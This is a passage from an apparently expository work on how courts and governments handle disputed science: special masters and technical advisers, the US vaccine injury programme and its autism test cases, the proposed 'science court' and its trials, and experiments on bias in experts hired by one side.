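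After seven days of trial, the judge looked for an economist to help him calculate damages and did not tell the lawyers. The government found out by accident when one of its lawyers telephoned an economist at Brown University, who mentioned that the judge had called him too and that he had already worked on the case for the family. The judge hired a different economist, Arthur Mead, met him twice and awarded just over $11 million, including about $1.1 million for lost earnings.

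On appeal, the government argued that the judge should have followed Rule 706, which would have let the lawyers question Mead. In *Reilly v. U.S.* (1988), Judge Selya rejected this argument because Rule 706 covers only expert witnesses, and Mead had given no evidence. The government had also weakened its position because it neither objected when the judge told the lawyers of his plan nor asked for Mead's advice in writing. But the court wanted such appointments to be rare. Campbell's *Encouraging more effective use of court-appointed experts and technical advisors* quotes the court calling the adviser a "sounding board" and the appointment a "near-to-last resort".

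The parties can cross-examine a court-appointed expert and object to a master's report. They can't cross-examine an adviser or object to the adviser's report unless the judge arranges it, and Campbell notes that some courts have not let them see the report. Judges can choose to be more open, as Judge Jones was with his advisers' reports in the Oregon breast-implant cases.

In practice the roles overlap. Cecil and Willging found that accountants appointed as experts often worked like masters, reviewing records and reporting what a claim was worth. Some judges preferred to call them experts so that the parties could cross-examine them. An adviser can also do more than explain. *Special Masters' Incidence and Activity* (Willging, Hooper and colleagues, 2000) describes one who suggested to the judge during breaks how he might assess the experts' testimony. The judge raised on the record any advice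 he meant to rely on. Otherwise, the parties would have had no chance to answer an opinion that might have decided the case.

### The vaccine injury programme

Most masters appointed under Rule 53 take a case and then return to their usual work, but the United States also has a permanent group of masters who hear vaccine injury claims. Congress created the compensation programme in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains that people who believe a covered vaccine injured them must generally file a petition against the government before they can sue the manufacturer. They do not have to prove fault, and a tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for the awards.

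An official table lists injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they appear. A petitioner whose injury matches the table can rely on it to show causation. Other petitioners must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. This requires a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a suitable interval between vaccination and injury. Judge Shoob faced much the same question of causation about spermicide in *Wells*, but vaccine masters answer it repeatedly.

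The judges of the US Court of Federal Claims may appoint up to eight special masters, each for a four-year term. The masters are lawyers, and they rely on medical experts to explain the science. In the year to September 2025 they disposed of more than 1,300 petitions, or over 160 for each of the eight posts, though many petitions end in a settlement. More than 3,400 were still pending, which is about two and a half years' work at that rate.

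Vaccine masters have more power than most masters under Rule 53, because they decide cases instead of recommending findings. Their decision is final unless a party asks within 30 days for a judge of the court to review it. The judge considers questions of law afresh but normally accepts the master's factual findings unless they are arbitrary or capricious.

### The Omnibus Autism Proceeding

The programme's largest test began in July 2002, when the masters set up a joint proceeding for families who believed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. About 5,000 families filed claims. Their lawyers planned to present three theories, with three test cases for each, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *The Autism Proceedings*. They first argued that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine could cause autism in combination with vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based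 preservative. Their second theory was that thimerosal-containing vaccines alone could cause autism. They dropped the third, that the MMR vaccine alone could cause it, because they had already presented most of the evidence for that theory.

Three masters, George Hastings, Patricia Campbell-Smith and Denise Vowell, each heard one test case on each of the two remaining theories. The hearings started in June 2007, nearly five years after the proceeding began. The families' lawyers had asked for much of that time to gather evidence (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2016).

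In the first three cases, 28 experts testified and the parties filed 50 expert reports. The records contained 939 medical articles, compared with about ten in a typical vaccine case, and the hearings produced some 5,000 pages of transcript. Few judges and no jury could give one scientific question so much attention.

All three masters ruled against the families in February 2009. Hastings found the evidence "overwhelmingly contrary" to their claims, Courthouse News reported, and considered the government's experts "far better qualified, far more experienced, and far more persuasive". Shoob had relied on similar clues, such as qualifications and persuasiveness, and they could have misled Hastings too. But Hastings could also check what the experts said against far more research than Shoob had.

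Three different judges of the Court of Federal Claims upheld the decisions. Two of the families then appealed to the federal appeals court, which ruled against both in 2010. Judge Dyk wrote the opinion in one of those cases, *Cedillo*. In March 2010, the masters also rejected the thimerosal theory in all three of its test cases (Law360, *Fed. Claims Court Finds No Thimerosal-Autism Link*).

The three masters wrote separately about different children, so their agreement is some reassurance that the result did not depend on one person's reading of the science. But they drew on much of the same evidence, so their decisions were not three independent investigations. Large epidemiological studies, which have found no link between vaccines and autism, are better evidence that the masters were right.

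The court put the expert reports and transcripts on its website so that the other families could use them. The test cases did not end every claim. In *Hooker v. HHS* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2016), a special master decided a thimerosal claim that one family had filed in 2002.

Officials could also make the masters' findings irrelevant to future claims. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can change the table of injuries by regulation. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that, according to some news reports, an attempt to add autism was expected. Petitioners whose cases matched the new entry would no longer need to prove the theories that the masters had rejected, although opponents could challenge the change in court.

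### Time, experience and written reasons

The simplest argument for delegation is that masters have more time than judges. Willging and colleagues interviewed one master who had tutored a judge in a technical subject and saw "no way a judge can learn this stuff in a few days or weeks". Shoob had a weekend to read the studies in *Wells*. About half of the masters they interviewed who had worked before or during trial thought a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who handles much pretrial work, could have done everything they did. Most of the masters who held this view were magistrate judges themselves. The other half thought their work needed technical knowledge that most magistrate judges lack.

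The vaccine masters also benefit from hearing many cases. They don't have to learn how an epidemiological study works each time, and they can notice when an expert applies a stricter standard than in an earlier case. A master who heard both the asbestos and the silica claims could have noticed that Kaplan's radiologist changed his diagnoses, but a jury hearing only one claim could not.

But experience improves judgement much less when people never discover their mistakes. A vaccine master seldom learns whether a vaccine caused a particular child's seizures, and could become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate. A master's wrong belief would also affect many cases, as an error by Pointer's panel would. Having several masters decide separately reduces this danger, unless they all learned the same wrong lesson from the same experts.

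Written reasons make some of these mistakes easier to find. Unlike a jury's verdict, a master's report shows which expert the master believed and why, so the losing side can identify the step it disputes and scientists outside the case can check it. Supporters want courts to delegate more widely. The Colorado Judicial Branch (2026), for example, suggests in a paper on its rules that "court-appointed neutrals" could help judges assess whether expert reports are adequate.

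### Private conversations, light review and lost control

Private conversations between a master and a judge can defeat the purpose of a written report, because the parties cannot object to reasons they never see. Willging and colleagues found that such conversations were routine, yet judges had restricted them in only 2 of 61 appointments. Most of the conversations concerned scheduling or settlement, but one judge let a master share his views on substantive issues. Another master stopped speaking privately to the judge because he feared losing the parties' trust.

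The 2003 revision partly answers this objection. Judges must now specify in the appointment order when private communication is allowed, and the committee advised them to ordinarily forbid it between themselves and masters. Compliance was patchy at first. Kesan and Ball (2009), in *A Study of the Role and Impact of Special Masters in Patent Cases*, examined 56 appointment orders and found that only 38 addressed such communication, though some of the orders may predate the requirement.

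Judges also rarely disagree with masters. Across 58 reports in the earlier study, judges adopted findings of fact in 25, modified them in 3 and rejected them in none. They rejected a master's recommendations only twice. In the patent cases Kesan and Ball studied, judges adopted 22 reports unchanged, modified 5 and rejected 1. The masters may have done excellent work, or the judges may have deferred too readily. A judge who appointed a master for lack of time or technical knowledge is poorly placed to find the master's errors.

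The stricter standard of review helps only if someone objects and the judge is willing to do the work. One judge who had promised to decide objections afresh told the researchers that he had to redo some of the master's work and wished he had reviewed it only for clear error. The more carefully a judge checks a master's findings, the less time the appointment saves. Light review is easier to defend in the vaccine programme, where the master may know the science better than the reviewing judge, but it also makes a master's mistakes harder to correct.

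The parties lose some control too. Some judges appointed their own former law clerks, and lawyers who disliked the choice were reluctant to tell the judge. Willging and colleagues found that judges were less likely to appoint a master when a party objected, so the parties have some power to prevent an appointment. Vaccine petitioners have a stronger safeguard. They can withdraw if the master has not decided within 240 days, or reject the final judgment, and then sue the manufacturer, although the law limits what they can sue for.

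### Speed, cost and reversals on appeal

Willging and colleagues searched the records of 445,729 federal cases that ended in 1997 and 1998. They counted court-appointed experts and similar helpers as masters, and estimated that judges or parties formally considered an appointment in 2.7 cases per 1,000. They analysed a random sample of cases in detail and interviewed judges, masters and lawyers from 33 of them.

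Nearly everyone the researchers interviewed thought appointing a special master had been worthwhile. But only about half of the lawyers in cases with pretrial or trial masters thought it had produced a quicker result, and most said it had made the case more expensive. Among the 12 appointments for which the researchers could find the total fee, the median was about $63,000, and a quarter cost at least $315,000. The researchers chose the interview cases to illustrate particular issues, so these opinions may not be typical.

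Kesan and Ball studied 116 patent cases that ended in 2005 or 2006 and whose records mentioned a special master. A master did identifiable work in 85 of them. The 116 cases lasted 1,321 days on average, compared with 444 for patent cases generally. But half of the cases had already lasted at least 475 days when the judge appointed a master, so judges were apparently turning to masters in disputes that had proved difficult. The longer average therefore doesn't show that masters cause delay.

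Kesan and Ball's most favourable result is that appeals courts at least partly reversed the trial court in 3 of 83 cases with masters (3.6%), compared with 11.7% of patent cases that lasted more than 1,000 days. They regard long cases as the fairer comparison because masters tend to work on complex ones. But about half of the cases in their own sample were shorter than 1,000 days, and a case that settles early produces no judgment to appeal. Among all patent cases, about 10% went to appeal and roughly 40% of those appeals led to at least a partial reversal, which implies a reversal rate of about 4%, almost the same as in cases with masters.

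The numbers are even smaller for questions that masters had actually worked on. Smith writes in *Complex Patent Suits* that research for the Federal Judicial Center shows patent interpretations "stand up better on appeal" when a master has helped. Kesan and Ball, who did their study at the Center's request, found 34 cases in which masters had worked on interpreting a patent. An appeals court reviewed the interpretation in only one of those cases and found it partly wrong.

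Kesan and Ball measure accuracy by reversals on appeal, but an appeals court mostly looks for legal errors and can leave a mistaken technical finding in place. Neither they nor Willging and colleagues compared masters' findings with independently established answers, so the effect of delegation on factual accuracy remains unmeasured.

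## The case for a science court

When a special master makes a technical finding in a lawsuit, a judge trained in law normally reviews it. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist at the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in which other scientists would judge disputed science in public before a government acted on it. The journalist Daniel Greenberg called it a "science court" in 1976. In *The Science Court*, the sociologist Allan Mazur (1993) thinks the nickname hurt the proposal almost from the start because it reminded people of the authorities who told Galileo that the sun went round the earth.

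### Kantrowitz's reasons

Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", which depend partly on science and partly on political or moral choices. Governments often have to make them before scientists agree. Officials usually took advice from committees of scientists, but Kantrowitz thought the members often had preconceived ideas and were not accountable to the public (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). An adviser who opposed nuclear power on moral grounds, for example, could present that opposition as a conclusion about radiation, and an official might not notice.

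He therefore wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political and moral ones, and to stop people from judging positions they had argued for. He wanted the institution to publish its findings so that the public could hold it accountable and other scientists could use or challenge them. In 1975 he added cross-examination, which would let each side expose the weaknesses in the other's case.

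The law professor James Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, gives a good reason for borrowing from the courts. Scientists can wait indefinitely for a correct answer, but officials have deadlines, and courts are used to giving answers that are reasonably reliable and final for the dispute at hand. Cross-examination would also deal with the common frustration of reading two learned discussions that reach opposite conclusions without answering each other's arguments.

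A science court combines the strengths of party experts and neutral ones. Scientists committed to each side look for the evidence, since they have the strongest reason to find it, and scientists with no stake in the dispute decide what it shows. Milgrom and Roberts's argument for competition between the parties holds only if the tribunal can recognise proof, which a panel of scientists should be able to do far more often than a jury.

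Under Kantrowitz's proposal, the panel's findings would stand only until new evidence appeared, and elected officials would still decide what to do about them.

### The task force's procedure

In 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea. Kantrowitz chaired it, and its members included Mazur, who had proposed a very similar procedure in 1973 before he knew of Kantrowitz's. The task force published its plan in the journal *Science* that August:

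1. The organisers choose a policy issue that depends on disputed scientific facts.
2. They invite interested groups to apply to argue each side, and select a case manager for each, much as a government selects contractors.
3. They appoint a panel of scientist judges, who are established experts in neighbouring fields but have no involvement in the dispute, and a neutral referee to run the proceedings.
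4. Each case manager writes a list of factual statements with supporting evidence. The referee sends it to the other side, which accepts or challenges each statement, and tries to settle differences that are only about wording.
5. At a public hearing, the case managers present evidence on the statements still in dispute and cross-examine each other.
6. The panel publishes a report. It lists the statements both sides accepted, gives findings on the disputed ones, and identifies those on which nobody knows enough to make a finding.

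Martin gives the sweetener saccharin as an example. A science court could decide whether saccharin causes cancer in people, to what degree and under what circumstances, but it would not decide whether the government should ban it.

About 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the proposed science court at Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, its best-known critic, came to endorse an experiment. By January 1977, 28 leaders of scientific societies had done the same. But Jimmy Carter became president that month, his administration had other priorities, and the federal experiment never took place. Kantrowitz later said that politicians and scientists in Washington had been unwilling to help create an institution they might not be able to control.

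### The Minnesota power line

The most serious attempt to hold a science court concerned a 172-mile, 400-kilovolt power line that two electricity cooperatives wanted to build across western Minnesota. According to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978), federal agencies refused to let the line follow interstate highways, where it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The cooperatives therefore planned to run it diagonally across farmers' fields.

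Governor Rudy Perpich's staff thought the farmers' three main complaints were about how much they would be paid, whether the cooperatives had followed the law, and whether the line was safe. The staff believed the courts and the legislature should settle the first two. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the third, and the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation indicated they would pay for it.

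The two sides never agreed to a science court at the same time. Helland's (1978) *Chronology of Power Line Controversy*, a memo for Minnesota's House of Representatives, records that on 19 November 1977 groups opposing the line told Perpich they would take part even if construction continued. On 30 November the cooperatives refused and suggested a scientific advisory committee instead. On 19 December Perpich announced that the cooperatives had changed their minds, but the next day the opponents decided to support a science court only if construction stopped. The governor's office invited both sides to a meeting on 17 January 1978 to start choosing case managers. The opponents did not come, and state troopers arrested 14 protesters that day.

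The demand to stop construction is understandable. Minnesota's Supreme Court had ruled for the cooperatives in September, so they might have finished the line before any panel reported. The cooperatives promised to reduce the voltage or dismantle the line if it proved hazardous, but the farmers would have had to trust them to do so.

The sides also disagreed about what the court should decide. Perpich and the cooperatives wanted to limit it to health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider whether anyone needed the line, what other routes were possible and whether the cooperatives should be able to take land by compulsory purchase. They also wanted the governor to be the judge, but Perpich rejected both the wider scope and that role.

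Barry Casper, a physicist, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist, interviewed farmers who had joined the protest. They concluded that the farmers' main objection had always been to losing their land without their consent, for a public need they doubted, rather than to any danger to health. The farmers had talked about health partly because official procedures, such as environmental impact statements, allowed them to raise it, and partly because uncertain dangers help a protest movement recruit. Even a perfect finding on health would therefore not have settled the main dispute.

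Kantrowitz replied that a science court could consider the factual side of the farmers' wider concerns, as long as it stayed out of questions about values and ways of life. He thought the attempt had failed because the governor lacked the power to make anyone take part.

### A review of fusion reactors

In spring 1977 federal energy officials did have that power, and they used a similar procedure to compare 11 designs for fusion reactors because they thought ordinary peer review would take too long. Advocates defended each design, which they had usually helped develop, and critics looked for weaknesses in its physics and engineering. A panel of plasma physicists, reactor specialists and an electricity industry representative then scored each design on the soundness of its physics, the prospects for the technology it needed and how desirable the finished reactor would be.

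James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased with the process, although some critics had not understood their role or taken it seriously enough. The participants behaved "much more like scientists than lawyers", and critics sometimes changed their minds about a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. This is useful evidence against the fear that adversarial hearings make scientists more stubborn. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because there was no public quarrel over the designs and the organisers controlled the research money. Decker was also assessing a process he had helped to organise, and his satisfaction does not show that the panel scored the designs correctly.

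Merely proposing a science court may have helped in another dispute. Early in 1977 the editor of a cancer journal suggested holding one on routine X-ray screening for breast cancer. He later reported that the possibility had been enough to get the relevant medical societies to agree on guidelines.

### Mazur's exchange of statements

Mazur wanted to know whether a referee could get hostile experts to state their disagreement clearly. The whole procedure depends on this step, and the referee cannot make anyone cooperate. Mazur tried it on another power-line dispute, in New York State, where scientists disagreed about whether the electric and magnetic fields around very high-voltage lines were harmful. *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981) describes what happened.

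Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, thought the fields might be dangerous. Mazur asked them for a list of their factual claims and sent it to four experts who had argued that the lines were safe. The first list contained three claims: that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that fields from the lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show that any such effect is harmless.

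Most of the other experts replied that these claims were vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, and "likely" had no clear threshold. To refute the first claim, someone would have to prove that the fields could never have any effect. Mazur thinks experts in heated disputes often retreat to claims like these because they are hard to disprove, not necessarily because the experts mean to mislead anyone. He gives the example of an opponent of supersonic aircraft who said their exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent", which would be true even if the reduction were tiny.

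Becker and Marino then wrote a second list, claiming that people exposed for as little as five years to the fields of a specified 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They named measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. An opponent could now refute the claims by comparing exposed and unexposed people and finding no more difference than chance would produce.

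Two of the four experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge. He suggested improvements, including a complete list of measurements, so that Becker and Marino could not name new ones if the first set showed nothing. The fourth did not comment. The exchange also corrected Becker and Marino's belief that one of their opponents thought weak fields could not have biological effects, which he told Mazur was not his view. The two sides had argued for about three years and testified in the same hearings with almost no direct contact.

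A few letters therefore made untestable claims testable. Nobody carried out the tests, so officials had a better question but still no answer. Becker and Marino also helped write the published account, but their opponents did not.

The experts who thought the lines were safe then refused to debate. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science". Others feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility, or that an untried procedure might contradict established scientific bodies. In 1993 Mazur remembered the ending differently, writing that he had stopped the exercise because it had already shown he could isolate the factual issues.

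### Whether the judges are necessary

Kantrowitz ran several looser hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on the health effects of chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State and on the proposed "Star Wars" missile defence system. They were run like college seminars, and participants could not discuss policy. Mazur drew on these hearings and his own exchange when he looked back in 1993.

Mazur reported that opposing experts always disagreed about less than anyone had expected. The most useful results were a list of relevant facts both sides accepted and a shorter list of those they still disputed. Experts in court produce something very similar when they write a joint statement. The remaining disputes could never be settled at the time, usually because nobody had suitable data. A panel of judges would presumably have reported that nobody knew the answer, so Mazur concluded that the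 science court probably did not need judges. He would now keep only the referee and treat the process as a form of mediation.

Mazur's conclusion is persuasive for subjects like those he studied, where the data were missing. It also removes the most controversial part of the proposal. But the evidence for it comes from a few informal hearings run by the idea's promoters, and he assumed, without testing it, that scientist judges would have recognised the gaps in the data.

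Some disputes have an answer that a competent panel could give. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) describes the case of Sally Clark, an English lawyer whose two baby sons died. At her trial for murder, a paediatrician put the chance of two sudden infant deaths in one family at 1 in 73 million. He had multiplied 1 in 8,543, his figure for one such death, by itself. That is correct only if the two deaths were independent, and they might not have been, since brothers share genes and a home. Clark spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction.

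An exchange of statements might have exposed the paediatrician's assumption, but if he had insisted on it, a mediator could only have listed it as a disputed fact. A statistician on a panel could have said the assumption was unjustified. People outside the dispute need that judgement because they cannot tell from a list of disagreements whether the two sides have equally good arguments.

Officials may also need an estimate when nobody can be certain. The fusion panel scored unproven designs, and those scores were more useful for planning research than a statement that the experts disagreed. Martin wanted any such procedure to label uncertainty and put a number on it where possible. Mediation might produce a number, but opponents who disagree about the risk have little reason to agree on one.

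### Separating facts from values

Critics most often objected that nobody can cleanly separate scientific facts from values. Mazur finds this puzzling, because he and Kantrowitz never had serious trouble doing it. People can ask whether the chemicals at Love Canal made the neighbours ill without first agreeing on what the government owes them. Mazur accepts that values influence all research to some degree, but thinks a science court needs to remove only the obvious policy preferences that divide the two sides. Values that both sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision, can stay.

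Martin identifies a harder case, in which scientists do not know a quantity. They often assume a value for it in a mathematical model, and the assumption can hide a decision about how cautious to be. Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses and nobody knows what it does at low ones. A model in which the risk falls in proportion to the dose will predict some cancers among people who eat a little of it, while a model with a safe threshold may predict none. A regulator who sees only the final figure will not know that someone has already chosen between caution and optimism. Martin proposes stating such assumptions openly and showing how they affect the result. A science court is well suited to this, because the side disadvantaged by an assumption has good reason to point it out.

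### Who chooses the question

Casper also argued that choosing which questions matter is itself a political decision. Mazur's reply doesn't answer this objection. In Minnesota, the question of whether the line would harm people's health could be separated from the question of whether to build it, but the farmers complained that the governor had picked the wrong question.

The wording of a question can matter just as much. The Scientist's *Contemplating a Science Court* suggests asking a panel whether a missile shield in space is technically feasible, but not whether to deploy one. Whoever defines "feasible" decides much of the answer, because a shield that stops nine missiles in ten might be a success if the aim is to make an attack less attractive but a failure if the aim is to protect every city.

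Letting each side submit its own factual statements is a partial solution. Kantrowitz, in his reply to Casper and Wellstone, would have let the farmers submit claims about electricity demand or alternative routes. But whether the cooperatives should be able to take someone's land is not a factual question, and people may neglect it if the procedure draws money and publicity to the factual ones.

### Too much certainty and too few neutral judges

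The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin feared that people would treat a science court's finding as more definite than the panel intended. This was more realistic than some critics' comparison of the court to the regime in George Orwell's *1984*. Others feared that scientists with minority views would find it harder to get research money. The plan addressed some of these fears by requiring the panel to say where it could make no finding and by making its report purely advisory, but this would not control how newspapers or politicians used the report. Judges in other courts, for example, cited the report of Judge Pointer's breast-implant panel when they excluded similar evidence. But officials have to act on some view of the science, and a published finding with its reasons is easier to challenge than private advice.

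Finding neutral judges was another problem. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone who understood a dispute well enough to judge it would probably already have a firm opinion. The task force proposed choosing scientists from neighbouring fields. The history of "voiceprints" supports this approach, because courts excluded that evidence only when they heard from such scientists. But outsiders may miss a flaw that only a specialist would see, so they depend more heavily on the opposing case manager to point it out.

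Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, thought that adversarial procedures were designed more for fairness than for finding the truth, so a hearing could give a weak conclusion more authority than it deserved. The experiments on party experts make this worry reasonable when laypeople decide, but nobody has tested whether scientists from neighbouring fields are equally bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

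### Why one side always refuses

Mazur found that in every case the side losing the political fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be pushed. The winning side saw that a hearing could do little to improve its position and might damage it. In Minnesota, both sides changed their minds, but the cooperatives' first refusal came two months after they won in the state's highest court.

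The proposal's most serious practical weakness is that a science court had no power to make anyone appear, whereas an ordinary court can decide a case even if the defendant would prefer to avoid it. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, concluded from the Minnesota case and the published debate that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagree, but is no longer effective once the wider public has joined the dispute. The fusion review fits this conclusion well, since it dealt with a technical choice and the officials in charge could insist on it.

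A hearing could still help people who have not taken a side. Mazur and his co-authors accepted that its report would probably not change the minds of committed opponents. They hoped it would influence the rest of the public, who have interests at stake and no easy way to tell which experts to believe.

### Smaller procedures and specialised courts

Martin was an early defender of the idea. In *The Proposed "Science Court"* (1977), he preferred Kantrowitz's model to the alternatives, suggested refinements and worked through an imaginary case. Two years later he thought a grand new institution would suit only a few questions of national importance. He wanted existing government agencies to adopt the procedure in cheaper forms. Officials are more likely to accept changes to their own procedures than a rival institution that reduces their authority. One group would draft general guidelines, and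 a permanent second group would help each agency adapt them. Every version would need impartial referees or judges, a clear account of uncertainty and a way to make opponents answer each other in the same terms.

Other reformers wanted to apply the idea to lawsuits. In 1981 William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg proposed that juries of college graduates, or tribunals of expert judges without a jury, should decide complex cases. At the end of the 1980s Troyen Brennan proposed an expert panel for cases about hazardous substances. Jurs wants Congress to create a federal court for the most complex scientific and technical cases. He argues that *Daubert* has increased the need for one, because judges must now assess the quality of scientific methods themselves. He also argues that specialised courts for bankruptcy and patent appeals have worked well.

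A specialised court avoids two of the difficulties that defeated Kantrowitz's version. It can compel the parties to appear, and the law already defines much of what they must prove, so there is less room to argue over what the question should be. But it gives up his separation of facts from policy, because the same court would decide both what the chemical did and who must pay for it. Its decisions would also bind the parties, so a scientific mistake would do more harm than one in an advisory report.

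Sevier thinks earlier proposals failed because they promised accuracy and neglected people's wish to have a say in the proceedings. He designed a science court that mixes adversarial and judge-led methods. Participants in his experiments preferred it to other ways of handling scientific evidence and expected it to be more accurate and more legitimate. These results may help reformers design a court the public would accept, but because they measure only expected accuracy, they do not show whether such a court would reach more correct decisions.

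### Zeynep Pamuk's citizen jury

Zeynep Pamuk, a political scientist, revived the idea of a science court in her 2022 book *Politics and Expertise*, replacing the scientist judges with ordinary citizens. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she explains that the organisers would pose a policy question with two clear sides, such as whether a country should have a strict or a looser lockdown during an epidemic. Scientists would defend each side and question each other about their evidence and how uncertain it was. A randomly selected jury would then choose between the two policies, bringing its own political beliefs to the decision.

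Pamuk rejects Kantrowitz's separation of facts from values because she thinks people cannot sensibly debate the science without knowing how a government will use it. She also thinks a court made up only of scientists is elitist. Her version would have given the Minnesota farmers much more of what they wanted, since a jury could have considered their land as well as their health. It would not have solved the framing problem, because someone must still choose the two policies, and the best policy may be neither of them.

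Her strongest argument is that hiding disagreement can damage trust. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, American officials were unanimous in telling the public not to wear masks, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. She argues that when the advice changed in April 2020, people found the new advice harder to believe. A public hearing would have shown them that the question was open. She accepts that people who see scientists disagree may conclude that scientists know nothing. But she thinks they would also see the limits of the disagreement, since nobody would be arguing, for example, that vaccines are useless.

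That depends on who chooses the scientists. If each side can pick its own, the jury may think the field is divided when it isn't, as Gross thinks happened in *Wells*. Pamuk's jurors would also face Learned Hand's problem of choosing between experts. She agrees that scientific literacy would have to improve for the court to succeed, although jurors would not need to become experts. Kantrowitz used scientist judges to avoid relying on that improvement.

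## Whether the procedure changes what experts say and what lay people decide

Psychologists have run controlled experiments on two disputed questions. One is whether experts become less partisan when they testify together, as McClellan and Rares think and Edmond doubts. The other is whether jurors trust a neutral expert too much. In an experiment, researchers can present the same dispute under several procedures and randomly assign participants to them.

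### The same files, scored for opposite sides

Lawyers pick experts who already lean their way, and experts shift toward a side after it hires them. Records of real cases usually mix these two causes of partisanship. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) cites an asbestos study in which radiologists working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a panel of reviewers retained by defence lawyers found them 4.5% of the time. The comparison therefore shows how far apart the two sides' doctors were, but not why they differed or which group was nearer the truth.

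Psychologists found a similar pattern in 23 Texas trials over sexual violence. Experts for both sides had scored the same offenders on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which rates 20 items, such as lack of remorse, for a total between 0 and 40. The prosecution's experts gave scores 1.03 standard deviations higher, according to Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and a difference this large means the average prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 85% of the defence experts would. Lawyers had chosen these experts too, so the trials could not show whether anyone had changed their opinion after being hired.

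Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated the two causes by assigning experts to sides at random. They recruited 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who believed they were joining a large, genuine consultation. The experts trained for two days on the checklist and on the Static-99R, which estimates the risk that a sexual offender will reoffend, largely from facts such as age and past convictions. Each then met a lawyer who pretended to hire them for the prosecution or the defence and hinted at more paid work to come. They were paid $400 a day to score up to four offenders, and all received the same four files.

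The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. On the checklist, the difference was clear for three of the four offenders, and Short puts it at 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. On the Static-99R, it was only 0.14 to 0.42, mostly too small to rule out chance. The Static-99R leaves an evaluator less to interpret, which probably explains why the evaluator's side affected its scores less.

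Murrie and Boccaccini also compared pairs of experts from opposite sides. For the three offenders with a clear effect, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that more than a quarter of the pairs differed by over six points on the checklist in the direction allegiance would predict. Ordinary measurement error should produce a difference that large in about 2% of pairs. The other pairs differed by less or in the opposite direction, so allegiance did not affect every expert equally.

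Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that he and his colleagues were surprised by how easily they found the effect. The experts had met the lawyer only briefly and had read identical files. In a real case, an expert may work with one side's lawyers for months and see mainly what they provide, so the bias could be larger. But the experiment ended with the scoring, so it cannot show whether the prospect of cross-examination would have restrained the experts.

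The experiment also measured partisanship but not accuracy. Because the sides were random and the files identical, a systematic difference between the groups must have come from the side the experts thought they were on. At least one group must therefore have been biased, but nobody could tell which without correct scores for the four offenders. In 2020, the Canadian researchers Adams and Jung tried to provide a standard for comparison. They collected 261 sentencing decisions in sexual assault cases and compared the experts' Static-99R scores with their own. More of the prosecution's experts had scored offenders higher than the researchers did. The defence's experts tended to give lower scores, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

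### Why a reminder of duty may not help

Experts apparently do not notice the bias in themselves. Murrie and Boccaccini surveyed their participants afterwards and reported to the US National Science Foundation (the grants database Grantome reproduces the report) that all of them agreed allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. Older clinicians considered younger ones more vulnerable, and public-sector clinicians suspected those in private practice. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers sent participants their scores so they could see how they compared, but even that did not change their minds.

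Rules of conduct in Australia and Ontario tell experts to be impartial, but an expert who already feels impartial has no reason to change anything. Short tested a reminder of the Ontario rule on 38 students. They read a police interrogation along with emails and a report from an expert working for the defence, and some also read about an expert's duty to the court. The reminder did not reduce their bias towards the defence.

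The result fits Murrie and Boccaccini's surveys but adds little support to them. With about 19 students in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect, and the students were not experts. They had also read a one-sided report, which might have persuaded them. In Short's first experiment, 82 students estimated the chance that the suspect was guilty. Those who read only the interrogation averaged 65%, while those who also read the prosecution's materials averaged 66% and those who read the defence's averaged 44%. The defence's report argued that police had coerced the confession, which could have convinced a student with no loyalty to either side.

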